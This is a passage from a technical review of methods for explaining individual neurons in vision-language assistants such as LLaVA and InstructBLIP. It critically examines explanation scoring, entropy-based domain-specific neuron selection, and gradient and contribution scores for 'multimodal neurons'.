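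A more thorough approach allows several explanations per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for text-only models. It collects about 1,000 excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. If the descriptions differ greatly, the neuron counts as polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things.

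To check the descriptions, the researchers measured how often a neuron fired more strongly on text generated from a description than on control text. The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Picking the best of five inflates the score, but descriptions taken from other neurons reached only 0.65 when selected the same way. For LLaVA, one could take the images that activate a neuron most strongly, cluster their active regions, and test each cluster's explanation on new images from that cluster. The bracket neuron should then have two explanations that both score well. A neuron whose scores stay low in every cluster would need a different diagnosis.

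### High scores can mislead too

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each explanation, and the neurons fired on only 64% of them. Of the words on which the neurons fired, only half fit the explanation. In tasks that depended on the explained concept, replacing a neuron's activation with its value from a different input had little or no effect on the answer.

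They trace the mismatch to how the test samples are chosen. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score uses five excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. A random excerpt will rarely contain "2001", so the mistake almost never lowers the score.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested this weakness systematically. They made each neuron's correct concept too broad by labelling randomly chosen extra inputs as examples of it, doubling the number of examples. A sound measure should then give a lower score. Correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation over a mix of top and random inputs fell for only 60%.

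Xu and colleagues tested explanations only on samples from each neuron's top 20, with no random ones. An explanation that is too broad for the picture, such as "indoor settings", still scores lower because it also covers inactive patches. But if a neuron responds only to desk lamps, and its top images contain no other lamps, "lamps" and "desk lamps" produce the same outlines and the same score. Adding images that contain other lamps would distinguish the two explanations.

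### Generated images, blank images and captions

Some later methods create the test images instead of searching for them. *LINE* (2026), which explains neurons in vision models, has a language model propose concepts, generates pictures of them, records how the neuron responds, and repeats the process. Tests based on generated inputs tend to err in the opposite direction, favouring explanations that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. If a neuron responds to all cats, every generated picture of a black cat will activate it, so "black cats" will look like the correct explanation.

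Ferrando and colleagues generate explanations without example images. They feed the vision encoder a blank white picture, add one unit's direction to the activations at every position, and ask the assistant what it sees. For Gemma 3, the resulting explanations matched those from masked top images on overlap (both 0.211) but scored lower with generated images (0.675 against 0.723). Combining the intervention with the masked top images raised the generated-image score to 0.788. This method would be harder to interpret for a feed-forward neuron, because adding the neuron's output row shows what it contributes, which may differ from what it responds to.

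Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, avoided the all-or-nothing outline by dividing each image into a grid. A captioning model described each cell, and a language model used the caption to predict a graded activation for that cell. They applied this method to sparse autoencoder units in vision encoders, checked the scores in a user study, and compared them with standard measures of how interpretable such units are. The standard measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. Finding out whether sparse autoencoder units are easier to explain than LLaVA's own neurons would therefore require scoring both with the same method on the same images.

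## Comparing firing rates across medical, satellite, driving, document and everyday images

Huo and colleagues started from images, rather than from written explanations of individual neurons, and looked for domain-specific neurons in five domains: medical images, satellite pictures, driving scenes, documents and everyday photographs. They applied their method, MMNeuron, to the general-purpose versions of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, without further training on any single domain.

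The method comes from research on multilingual models. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) searched text-only models such as LLaMA-2 for neurons that fire mainly on one or two languages. Huo and colleagues applied the method to image domains instead of languages.

### From firing rates to an entropy score

One question-answering dataset represents each domain: PMC-VQA for medicine, RS-VQA for satellite pictures, LingoQA for driving, DocVQA for documents and VQAv2 for everyday scenes. Each dataset supplied 10,000 to 21,000 samples. Huo and colleagues gave every domain nearly the same number of tokens, about 20 million in LLaVA-NeXT. Each input was an image and a plain question. They counted a neuron as firing on a token when its activation function's output exceeded zero.

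A neuron's firing rate in a domain is the number of tokens on which it fired, divided by the number of tokens it received. Every neuron therefore has five rates. Dividing each rate by the sum of all five gives shares q₁ to q₅, which add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

DAPE = −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ

DAPE stands for domain activation probability entropy. It is 0 if a neuron fires in only one domain, and ln 5 (about 1.61) if it fires equally often in all five.

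Suppose a neuron fires on 2% of the tokens in the everyday data, 30% in the medical data, 2% in the driving data, 3% in the document data and 3% in the satellite data. These rates add up to 40%, so their shares of the total are 0.05, 0.75, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. The entropy of these shares is 0.90, well below the maximum of 1.61, because three quarters of the total comes from the medical data.

The paper's printed formula uses the raw rates, although the text has just normalised them into shares. With raw rates, the medical neuron in the example scores 0.73, a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens in every domain scores 0.23, and one that fires on 99% of tokens in every domain scores 0.05. The last two would rank as more domain-specific than the medical neuron, even though their firing rates don't differ between domains. Tang and colleagues use normalised rates, so the printed formula is probably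 a slip.

Huo and colleagues then select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They do this separately for the vision encoder, the connector and the language model because activation patterns differ between these parts. They assign each selected neuron to every domain in which its firing rate exceeds a threshold, so one neuron can belong to several domains. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value.

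### What the lowest 1% can contain

A rule that selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy will find candidates in any data, even in everyday photographs divided at random into five sets. The counts alone don't show how low the entropies are. To show that the real domains differ, researchers would need to compare their entropies with those from random sets.

Random sets would also reveal a second problem, which is that entropy depends only on the ratios between the rates. A neuron that fires on three tokens out of 100 million has an entropy of 0 if all three happen to come from the same domain. Even if each firing were equally likely to fall in any of the five domains, this would happen one time in 25. Such a neuron would rank ahead of the one that fires on 30% of medical tokens.

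The threshold is meant to exclude these cases. Tang and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the same percentile. In the largest LLaMA-2 model this came to 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half the tokens of at least one language. A threshold that high would remove the rarely active neurons, but it would also reject the medical neuron in the example, whose highest rate is 0.30. A very low threshold could select mostly neurons that hardly ever fire. Without the threshold's value, it is hard to know what kind of neuron the published counts describe. This is a practical concern for the vision encoders, because Huo and colleagues found neurons in both of them that did not fire on any image.

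Firing rates also ignore how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 0.1 and 0.3 on every token of an everyday photograph and between 2 and 4 on every token of a scan. Its activation distinguishes the two perfectly, but its firing rate is 100% in both, so it looks unspecific. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this in text-only models by comparing the full range of a neuron's activations in each language, including the negative values that a firing rate treats as inactivity. On Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the single-language neurons chosen this way damaged the intended language 4.9 times as much per neuron as intervening on those chosen by the entropy of firing rates. Nobody appears to have tried the same comparison with image domains.

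### Counts for each domain

| Model and part | Satellite | Driving | Medical | Everyday | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, vision encoder | 465 | 168 | 233 | 65 | 409 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, connector | 20 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 2,120 | 1,536 | 915 | 683 | 423 |
| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 891 | 279 | 488 | 94 | 916 |
| InstructBLIP, connector | 72 | 334 | 206 | 39 | 175 |
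| InstructBLIP, language model | 1,419 | 1,567 | 774 | 410 | 556 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, satellite images have the most domain-specific neurons in the vision encoder, the connector and the language model. In InstructBLIP, documents have the most in the vision encoder, and driving images have the most in the connector and the language model. Everyday photographs have the fewest in every part of both models except LLaVA-NeXT's language model, where documents have fewer.

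Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain with many specific neurons is more demanding for the model, and that the model relies on general features for a domain with few. They infer from the encoder counts that satellite, document and medical images are visually very different from driving and everyday images. They also suggest that InstructBLIP is less proficient with driving questions. They take this reasoning from Tang and colleagues, who found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of six other languages. Tang and colleagues speculated that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to it.

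The English result has since become doubtful. In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the English neurons selected by firing rates did not measurably harm the model's English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found a set of English neurons that did matter, some of which work mainly through negative activations, so the entropy rule had missed English neurons that the model used. The low count for everyday photographs could have the same cause, because they may play roughly the same role for these assistants as English does for LLaMA.

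Accuracy doesn't follow the neuron counts either. LLaVA-NeXT has more satellite neurons in its language model than InstructBLIP (2,120 against 1,419), but it also answers more satellite questions correctly (42.5% against 34.7%). On driving questions, the two models have the same score and almost the same number of neurons. The counts are hard to interpret partly because the selection rule fixes how many neurons it selects in each part of a model. Selecting more neurons for satellite images leaves fewer for other domains, so a domain's count depends on which other domains are compared.

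The selected neurons are also less exclusive than the term "domain-specific" implies. One percent of the 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model is about 3,520, but the counts for the five domains add up to 5,677, so the average selected neuron belongs to at least 1.6 domains. When Huo and colleagues repeated the selection with the lowest 5%, or about 17,600 neurons, the counts added up to 52,278, an average of about three domains per neuron.

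Repeating the analysis with a 5% cut-off also changed which domain has the most neurons in four of the six parts. In InstructBLIP's language model, satellite pictures overtook driving (8,911 against 8,113), which weakens the case that driving is especially hard for that model. The top two domains also swapped places in both vision encoders, with documents taking the lead in one model and satellite pictures in the other. The ranking in LLaVA-NeXT's language model is the most stable part of the result. It did not change at 5%, and it was the same in the 13-billion-parameter version, where the counts run from 3,289 for satellite pictures to 605 for documents. But the size of the differences depends heavily on the cut-off. Satellite pictures have 3.1 times as many neurons as everyday photographs at 1%, and only 1.3 times as many at 5%.

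### The layer profile and the three-stage account

In the language models of both assistants, the number of domain-specific neurons per layer has two turning points, one in the intermediate layers and one near the output. Huo and colleagues propose that a language model processes image tokens in three stages. In the first several layers, it aligns the tokens further with word vectors, and many domain-specific neurons take part. In the second stage, it processes the content in a general form, and the number of these neurons falls sharply. In the third, it prepares the response, and the number rises again.

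They adapted this idea from *How do large language models handle multilingualism?* (2024), which suggests that a multilingual model converts a question into English, reasons in English, and then returns to the original language. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the layers of LLaMA-2. In the largest model, the second layer had about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

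The resemblance weakens the image-specific interpretation. LLaMA-2's specialised neurons are concentrated at both ends without any images, and the language models in LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP descend from the LLaMA family. The profile in the assistants could therefore reflect how such language models distribute specialised neurons, or how the entropy rule selects them. A direct check would be to run the rule on Vicuna alone with medical, legal and other texts and see whether the same turning points appear.

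For further support, Huo and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token predictions that the logit lens gives at each layer. This entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. It stays high in the early layers, drops sharply in the middle and rises slightly at the end, which matches the three stages. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, they report these averages for four layers:

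| Token type | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 28 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 8.27 | 8.38 | 3.34 | 3.62 |
| Text tokens | 8.18 | 8.47 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

Text tokens show the same high values in the early layers as image tokens do, even though they begin as word vectors and need no alignment with words. So the early plateau may only mean that the lens works badly on early layers, whose vectors are still far from a prediction. It is not evidence that the model is aligning image features.

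The small rise in entropy at the end has a similar problem. At these four layers, it appears only at image tokens. The model begins its answer from the last text token and never uses its predictions at image tokens, so the rise can't be part of choosing a response. At text tokens, entropy falls slightly between layers 28 and 40.

When InstructBLIP received a satellite picture of New York, the lens showed "Hermann" and "Baltimore" among the top predictions at one of the image tokens. The final layer's top prediction there was an end-of-text marker, with a probability below 40%. Huo and colleagues conclude that an image token resembles a mixture of concepts more than a single word. The generally higher entropy at image tokens fits this conclusion, but it would also fit vectors that don't correspond to words at all. Baltimore is the wrong city, though an American city is a plausible association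 for this picture, and we can't tell from a single example how often such associations appear by chance.

In the vision encoders, domain-specific neurons lie mostly in the early and intermediate layers, with the document neurons closest to the input. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the images' content, since documents consist largely of lines and shapes, while satellite and medical images contain objects such as buildings and organs. That is reasonable, because early layers in vision networks tend to respond to simple patterns. It also suggests that a "document neuron" in an early layer may respond to sharp black lines on a white background, whether or not they belong to a document.

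### Separating the picture from the question

The five datasets differ in their questions as well as their types of image, and LingoQA, the driving dataset, attaches several images to each question. A neuron that responds to the wording of driving questions, or to a second image that resembles the first, could therefore be mistaken for a driving neuron.

How much the wording of questions matters depends on the part of the model. The vision encoder never receives the question, so wording can't affect its counts. In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, wording should have a limited effect. Dividing 20 million tokens by the number of samples gives roughly 950 to 2,000 tokens per sample, and nearly all of these must be image tokens, because a question is seldom longer than a sentence. The question also comes after the image, so it cannot change a neuron's activity at image tokens. Wording could still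 determine the score of a neuron that fires only on text. For example, a neuron that fires only on "lung" has an entropy close to 0 but a tiny firing rate, so whether it counts as a medical neuron depends on the unstated threshold.

Question wording can affect InstructBLIP more, because its Q-Former reads the question, so the image tokens also depend on the wording. InstructBLIP uses only 32 image tokens, so a 16-token question would make up a third of the language model's input.

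The driving counts fit this concern. Driving has about 10% of the domain assignments in InstructBLIP's vision encoder, 40% in the Q-Former and 33% in the language model. The large increase comes at the Q-Former, where the question enters. Huo and colleagues attribute it to language and suggest that the model struggles to understand driving instructions. If that is right, many of these neurons respond to how people ask about driving, and calling them neurons for driving images is misleading. In LLaVA-NeXT, driving's share also rises, from 13% in the encoder to 27% in the language model. Wording is a less likely cause there, but the number of images could still be one, because the tokens of a later image can attend to those of an earlier one.

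*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) confirms, in text-only models, that format can affect which neurons are active. The study selected sets of neurons for samples from different subject areas and compared them. At a selection rate of 6.25%, two sets from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model, and two from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The study then kept the type of content fixed and compared multiple-choice questions with free-text prompts. Sets from the same format overlapped more than sets from different formats in all 24 combinations of model and selection rate. Subject and format both affected which neurons were selected, and a comparison of different datasets mixes the two effects.

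Multiple-choice options can be a particular problem. In a pilot experiment for *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), also with text-only models, including the options made the internal states at the final token cluster by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by the question's content. Huo and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the options when identifying neurons and adding them only when testing accuracy.

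Researchers would need to vary image domain and question format separately to distinguish their effects. They could ask the same questions about images from all five domains, such as "What is in the centre of this image?", with one image per question and all images at the same size. They could then ask each dataset's original questions about a single set of everyday photographs. Suppose a neuron in InstructBLIP fires on 30% of tokens when a scan comes with a medical question. The neuron responds to the image if the rate is 28% for scans with general questions and 3% for photographs with medical questions, and to the question if those two rates are reversed.

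For LLaVA-NeXT, it would be simpler to compute the rates from image tokens alone, which would remove most of the problem with wording. This needs no new data, but the difference in the number of images would remain. Another way to reduce the differences is to take all the groups from one benchmark, as Zhao and colleagues did for culture-sensitive neurons.

Even with identical questions, differences in firing rates between datasets may not be due to their domains. Huo and colleagues show that the outputs of CLIP's image encoder already form separate clusters for the five datasets. Many scans are grey with dark borders, for example, and a neuron that responds to those features would fire more on medical images without responding to anything medical. Testing the neurons on a second medical dataset and on black-and-white everyday photographs would help rule this out.

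### Later work on the same domains

No one appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on a newer assistant, and little later work looks at an assistant's own neurons in any of the four specialised domains. *From Heads to Neurons* includes an entropy-based selection method that it credits to Huo and colleagues, but it doesn't test DAPE. Its score measures how evenly a neuron's responses are split between firing and not firing, and the method favours high scores. A neuron that fires on half of all inputs therefore gets the top score even if it has no preference for any domain.

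Medicine has received the most attention. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) tested eight text-only models on medical documents. The researchers expected models trained further on medical text to activate more neurons because they assumed these models had more specialised ones, but the proportions were similar within each model family. This suggests that counting active neurons is a poor way to detect medical expertise. The models may still differ in specialisation, since two models can activate equally many neurons without activating the same ones.

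Most of the work with medical images uses sparse autoencoder units instead of a model's own neurons. *MedSAE* (2025) trained such units on the outputs of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, and had another model name them. One unit was named "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations", a label with a detection accuracy of 0.75. *NeuronEye* (2026) provides indirect evidence that medical images need their own units. It guides an assistant's attention with sparse autoencoder units learned from everyday photographs in VQAv2. This helps on tasks that depend on spatial details, but it lowered accuracy on medical questions from 65.3% to 63.1%. The researchers attribute the drop to the units not covering medical concepts.

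The "neurons" in more recent satellite research are also learned units that are not part of an assistant. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) used them to describe the landscape at 331 sites in Uganda. It used Qwen2.5-VL to label each unit by comparing the 12 sites where the unit was most active with 12 where it was inactive or nearly so. For driving, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder units in a small network that scores possible routes from one camera and has no language model.

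Research on documents has mostly moved from individual neurons to other parts of the model. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) traces the reading of text in images to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that these heads overlap with ones that copy ordinary text, and that training Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL to specialise in reading changes the strength of existing heads more than it creates new ones. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) examines the activations of whole layers and reports that a single direction accounts for 72.9% of the variation in the signal it studies. If reading depends mainly on attention heads and on directions spread over many neurons, a search for single feed-forward neurons would find few that are specific to documents, even if the model relies heavily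 on reading.

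## Scoring how strongly a neuron pushes toward a word in the description

A firing rate shows when a neuron is active, but not whether its activity affects the answer. Another group of methods starts from the answer. The model describes an image, the researcher picks a word from the description, such as "horse", and each neuron gets a score for how much it raised that word's logit. The neurons with the highest scores count as the model's horse neurons.

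### A language model trained only on text

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a model that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, a vision encoder that, unlike CLIP, was trained on images without captions. A single matrix connected the two and was the only part trained to turn images into captions. The model still described photographs about as well as a version that used CLIP instead of BEIT.

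Either the matrix or GPT-J must therefore turn image content into words. To find out which, Schwettmann and colleagues took the image tokens of 1,000 photographs as they entered GPT-J and looked up the five nearest word vectors for each. They used CLIPScore, which compares a text with an image, to rate how well these words fitted the photograph. Words near the real image tokens averaged 19.17, and words near random vectors 19.22. The model's captions scored 23.62. They conclude that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J.

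The test rules out only one kind of early translation. An image token could still encode "horse" in a direction that GPT-J's first layers can use but that is far from the word vector for "horse". The image tokens must contain the information in some form, because GPT-J receives nothing else about the picture.

### The gradient score and its ablation test

To find the neurons that do the translating, Schwettmann and colleagues computed

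score = z × ∂y/∂z

where y is the word's logit and z is the neuron's value at an image token, just before the activation function. The derivative ∂y/∂z measures how fast the logit changes when z changes slightly and the rest of the model responds as usual. If z is 2 and the derivative is 0.5, the score is 1, so setting z to zero should lower the logit by about 1.

The score is only an estimate, because a derivative describes small changes. Suppose the logit rises with z until z reaches 3 and then levels off. A neuron at z = 4 gets a score of zero, although switching it off might lower the logit a lot. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic". It is fast to compute, since one backward pass through the model gives the score of every neuron for a given word.

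The researchers took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for the first noun in each caption and multiplied each neuron's output row by the unembedding matrix to find the words it promotes. About half of the neurons had readable lists, meaning that at least seven of the top ten tokens were English words of three or more letters. One neuron in layer 14 fires on horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The words from the readable neurons had a CLIPScore of 23.43 with the corresponding image, against 21.74 when the researchers paired neurons and images at random. In all 12 object categories tested, the image patches where the neurons fired matched the object's outline better than the patches where random neurons from the same layers fired.

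Schwettmann and colleagues then switched neurons off in order of score. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, lowered the probability of the chosen word by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left that probability largely unchanged.

High-scoring neurons clearly affect the word's probability more than random ones do. But there was no activation-matched control, and a general breakdown of the captions would also lower that probability. The 80% drop is the combined effect of thousands of neurons, so we can infer little from it about any single "horse neuron".

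Most of the top neurons lie between layers 5 and 10 of GPT-J's 28. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes them as "in the deeper layers", which is right only in that they come after the connecting matrix.

### Dividing a word's logit among the neurons

Gradients take a lot of computation in a large model, so Pan and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't need them. Their 2023 preprint covered LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The final version, *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), added a third assistant, mPLUG-Owl2.

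At the last token, the final vector in the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector e, the attention updates a₁, a₂, … and the feed-forward updates m₁, m₂, … The logit of a word is the product of this final vector with the word's unembedding column v, so it splits into the same parts:

y = e·v + Σ aₗ·v + Σ mₗ·v

Each neuron's part of a feed-forward update is its activation o times its output row w, so the last term splits further, into one number per neuron:

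contribution score = o × (w·v)

If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the product of its output row with the column for "church" is 0.9, its contribution score for "church" is 1.8. Adding 1.8 to a logit makes the word about six times as likely relative to a word that the neuron doesn't affect (e^1.8 ≈ 6). But if the neuron also adds 1.7 to the logit for "chapel", it hardly changes the relative likelihood of the two words, so a high score for one word can exaggerate the neuron's effect on which word is generated.

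Pan and colleagues keep only the feed-forward term and drop the attention updates, which may contribute just as much to the word. They also leave out the normalisation before the final multiplication. The largest omission is probably a neuron's effect on later layers. A neuron in layer 10 may add little to "church" directly but trigger a neuron in layer 30 that adds a lot, and the score attributes that contribution entirely to the layer-30 neuron.

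The score also ignores a neuron's activity at the image tokens. If a neuron detects a steeple there and attention later carries this information to the last token, the detection adds nothing to the neuron's score. The gradient score was designed to measure such indirect effects.

### The "church" neurons

Pan and colleagues had the three assistants briefly describe 1,000 photographs from Flickr. For every noun in a description, they ranked all the neurons by contribution score and called the highest-scoring neurons "multi-modal neurons".

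For a photograph of a church in the snow, LLaVA's top neuron for "church" promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The second promotes "religious" and "Catholic", and the third promotes "Luther" and "Bishop". InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 have similar neurons. In LLaVA, the gradient score selected neurons whose top tokens look unrelated, such as "dex", "pill" and "backwards", but in mPLUG-Owl2 it found one neuron for snow and one for "church".

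Pan and colleagues compared the methods across all photographs by measuring how similar each noun was to the ten tokens that its top neurons promote most. They used several automatic measures, including BERTScore and BLEURT. They also tested a baseline that picks the neurons most active at the last token.

| Assistant and measure | Most active neurons | Gradient score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
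| LLaVA, BERTScore | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| LLaVA, BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP, BERTScore | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| InstructBLIP, BLEURT | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.160 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BERTScore | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, BLEURT | 0.068 | 0.101 | 0.183 |

The contribution score does best in every comparison, but the test is biased toward it. A neuron gets a high contribution score for "church" partly because its output row has a large product with the column for "church". The test then ranks tokens by that same product and checks whether the top ones resemble "church". *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists example neurons for several methods but leaves out the contribution score because the list displays that same quantity.

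A fairer comparison would be to switch off the top neurons from each method and measure which set lowers the word's probability more. Pan and colleagues didn't do this.

### Words that begin with the wrong token

Pan and colleagues score only the first token of a noun that consists of several, and examples in the paper's appendix show why this is a problem in practice. When LLaVA described a figurine as "possibly a toy", the top neuron for "toy" was one that promotes "to", "To" and "TO". Another of the top five promotes "to", "into" and the Chinese word for "to". These neurons seem to help spell the word, and nothing suggests that they relate to toys. Similarly, for a picture of a pitcher plant, the method selected an InstructBLIP neuron that promotes "pitch" and "baseball".

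"Fence" and "fists" share three of their top four neurons in LLaVA, even though they come from descriptions of two unrelated photographs. This is probably because the model splits both words after the "f". One of the three is neuron 212 in the last layer, whose top tokens are mostly punctuation and line breaks. It also ranks among the top neurons for "dirt" and "toy".

Wang identifies the restriction to single tokens as a limitation of earlier methods and instead models how several neurons jointly contribute to a concept. The simple score is still used, for example in the 2026 work by Fu and colleagues.

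Some of the appendix examples are also unreliable. For a picture of a motorcycle, the appendix lists the same neurons with the same scores for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, including neurons in layers 33 to 39, which InstructBLIP's 32-layer language model doesn't have. For mPLUG-Owl2, it lists one neuron as promoting "grass" for one picture and "man" for another, which cannot be right because the words a neuron promotes depend only on the model's weights. Both look like copying mistakes. They don't affect the averages over 1,000 photographs, but they limit what the individual examples can show.

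### Shuffled patches and different photographs

If a neuron stands for a concept, it should keep its high score when the image changes in ways that don't affect that concept. In their first test, Pan and colleagues shuffled the image tokens before they entered the language model and checked how many of the top neurons stayed the same. In all three assistants, more did under the contribution score than under the gradient score. For one photograph of a flowering tree, LLaVA gave the same caption both times, and all six nouns kept the same top four neurons. In another photograph, though, "doorway" kept only one of its top four.

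Shuffling is a milder change than it sounds, because the vision encoder has already processed the intact picture. The comparison also includes only nouns that appear in both captions, so "church" is excluded if the model no longer mentions it after shuffling.

Pan and colleagues next listed the top 100 neurons for each of five photographs of the same concept and counted how many neurons appeared in all five lists. They did this for 12 common concepts, such as "dog", "beach" and "window". The share was more than 20% in LLaVA and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient score, it was mostly below 10% in LLaVA, 30% in InstructBLIP and 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, almost none would appear in all five lists by chance.

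The photographs differ, but the researchers divide up the logit of the same word each time. A neuron that helps produce "dog" whenever the model is about to write it would pass both tests, regardless of what is in the picture. To see how much the picture matters, researchers could have the model complete a text-only sentence with "dog" and check whether the same neurons rank highest. Fu and colleagues found little overlap in InstructBLIP between neurons for text-only and image questions, which suggests that the word alone doesn't determine the ranking, but they studied factual questions rather than captions.

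### Why the specificity result is largely built in

A church neuron should push toward "church" and related words but not toward words in general. To test this, Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each image in a set and averaged its contribution scores separately over ten related words and ten random words. The averages for related and random words were 2.333 and 0.014 in LLaVA, 1.774 and 0.008 in InstructBLIP, and 1.295 and 0.003 in mPLUG-Owl2.

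Any neuron would show a gap like this, because the related words were the ones to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose a neuron's output row were meaningless, so that its products with LLaVA's 32,000 tokens were normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Its ten largest products would still average about 0.37. With an activation of 6, the neuron would score about 2.2 for "related" words and about 0 for random ones, close to the published result.

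The figures for 50 words also seem to contain a mistake. In every row, the average over 50 words is exactly a fifth of the average over ten, as if the researchers had divided the sum of ten scores by 50. Otherwise, the scores for the other 40 words would have to add up to almost exactly zero in every row.

A better test would choose the related words without looking at the neuron, for example "chapel" and "steeple" for a church neuron, and run the same calculation on other equally active neurons. Pan and colleagues came closer to this with a picture of a hotel lobby. They took the top neuron for each of eight nouns in LLaVA's caption and compared its scores across all eight. On a scale where the highest score is 1, no neuron scored above 0.03 for any noun but its own. The low scores are informative here because the nouns came from the caption.

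The exceptions in other pictures also make sense. In a caption about a man at a computer with a keyboard on his lap, the top neuron for "lap" scored 0.25 for "lap" and 0.17 for "computer". "Laptop neuron" may describe it better. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't average the scores over many images.

### Late layers, and whether the neurons are multimodal

In all three assistants, the neurons with high contribution scores are concentrated in the higher layers, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues found theirs mostly in the first third or so of GPT-J. The models differ, but the difference in scoring methods probably explains much of the discrepancy. In the church example, the neurons selected by gradient score were in layers 9, 20 and 24 of LLaVA, while those selected by contribution score were in layers 31, 34 and 39 of the same 40-layer model. Neurons near the output add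 to the logit directly, while earlier ones can also affect it through later layers, and only the gradient score includes this indirect effect. A concentration of high contribution scores in late layers therefore shows where the final push toward a word comes from, but not where the model recognises what is in the picture.

To get a high contribution score, a neuron only has to be active at the last token and have an output row that promotes the word. The last token is a text token, so a neuron can rank first without ever firing on an image token. A high score therefore doesn't show that a neuron is multimodal, meaning that it fires on both image and text tokens. A neuron that fires on pictures of churches and on the written word "church" still gets a low score if its output row doesn't promote "church".

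Pan and colleagues checked how the neurons in LLaVA relate to the image by mapping their activations back onto it. For "a man wearing a yellow hat", the neurons for "hat" were most active around the hat. But they present these maps as examples, without the comparison against random neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues made. They also didn't test whether the neurons respond to the same concept in text alone. Calling them word-promoting neurons would be safer.

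### Adding activation to account for indirect effects

Fang and colleagues tried to correct for what the contribution score leaves out. They studied GILL and NExT-GPT, two assistants that can generate images as well as text. Their method, NAM, uses the same direct contribution but counts it only for the word the neuron contributes to most. If a neuron adds 1.8 to "church" and 1.9 to "churches", NAM sets its contribution to "church" to zero.

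NAM then uses the neuron's activation as a stand-in for its indirect effects, on the reasoning that a very active neuron is more likely to influence later layers. It converts both numbers into shares of the total over all neurons, eˣ/Σeˣ, and takes the larger share as the final score. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but the activation is the same for every word being scored, so a neuron can rank high for "church" merely because it was very active when the model wrote the word.

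Fang and colleagues compared the words that the top neurons promote with captions of the images. The BERTScores for neurons behind the text output were:

| Method | GILL | NExT-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.486 ± 0.018 | 0.485 ± 0.026 |
| Activation alone | 0.624 ± 0.057 | 0.608 ± 0.065 |
| Contribution score | 0.618 ± 0.054 | 0.592 ± 0.046 |
| NAM | 0.640 ± 0.039 | 0.616 ± 0.042 |

NAM has the highest averages, but its lead over the contribution score and over activation alone is well within the stated ranges. Activation alone does as well as the contribution score, which is surprising because Pan and colleagues found it far worse in LLaVA (0.236 against 0.794). The two papers tested different assistants, and one compared the neurons' words with whole captions while the other used single nouns. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

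Another method in the comparison added noise to neurons and measured how the output changed. It did worst in GILL, with a BERTScore of 0.273. However, to save time, Fang and colleagues added noise to many neurons at once and divided the resulting change equally among them. This can't distinguish an important neuron from an idle one in the same batch, so the low score is weak evidence against choosing neurons by their measured effects.

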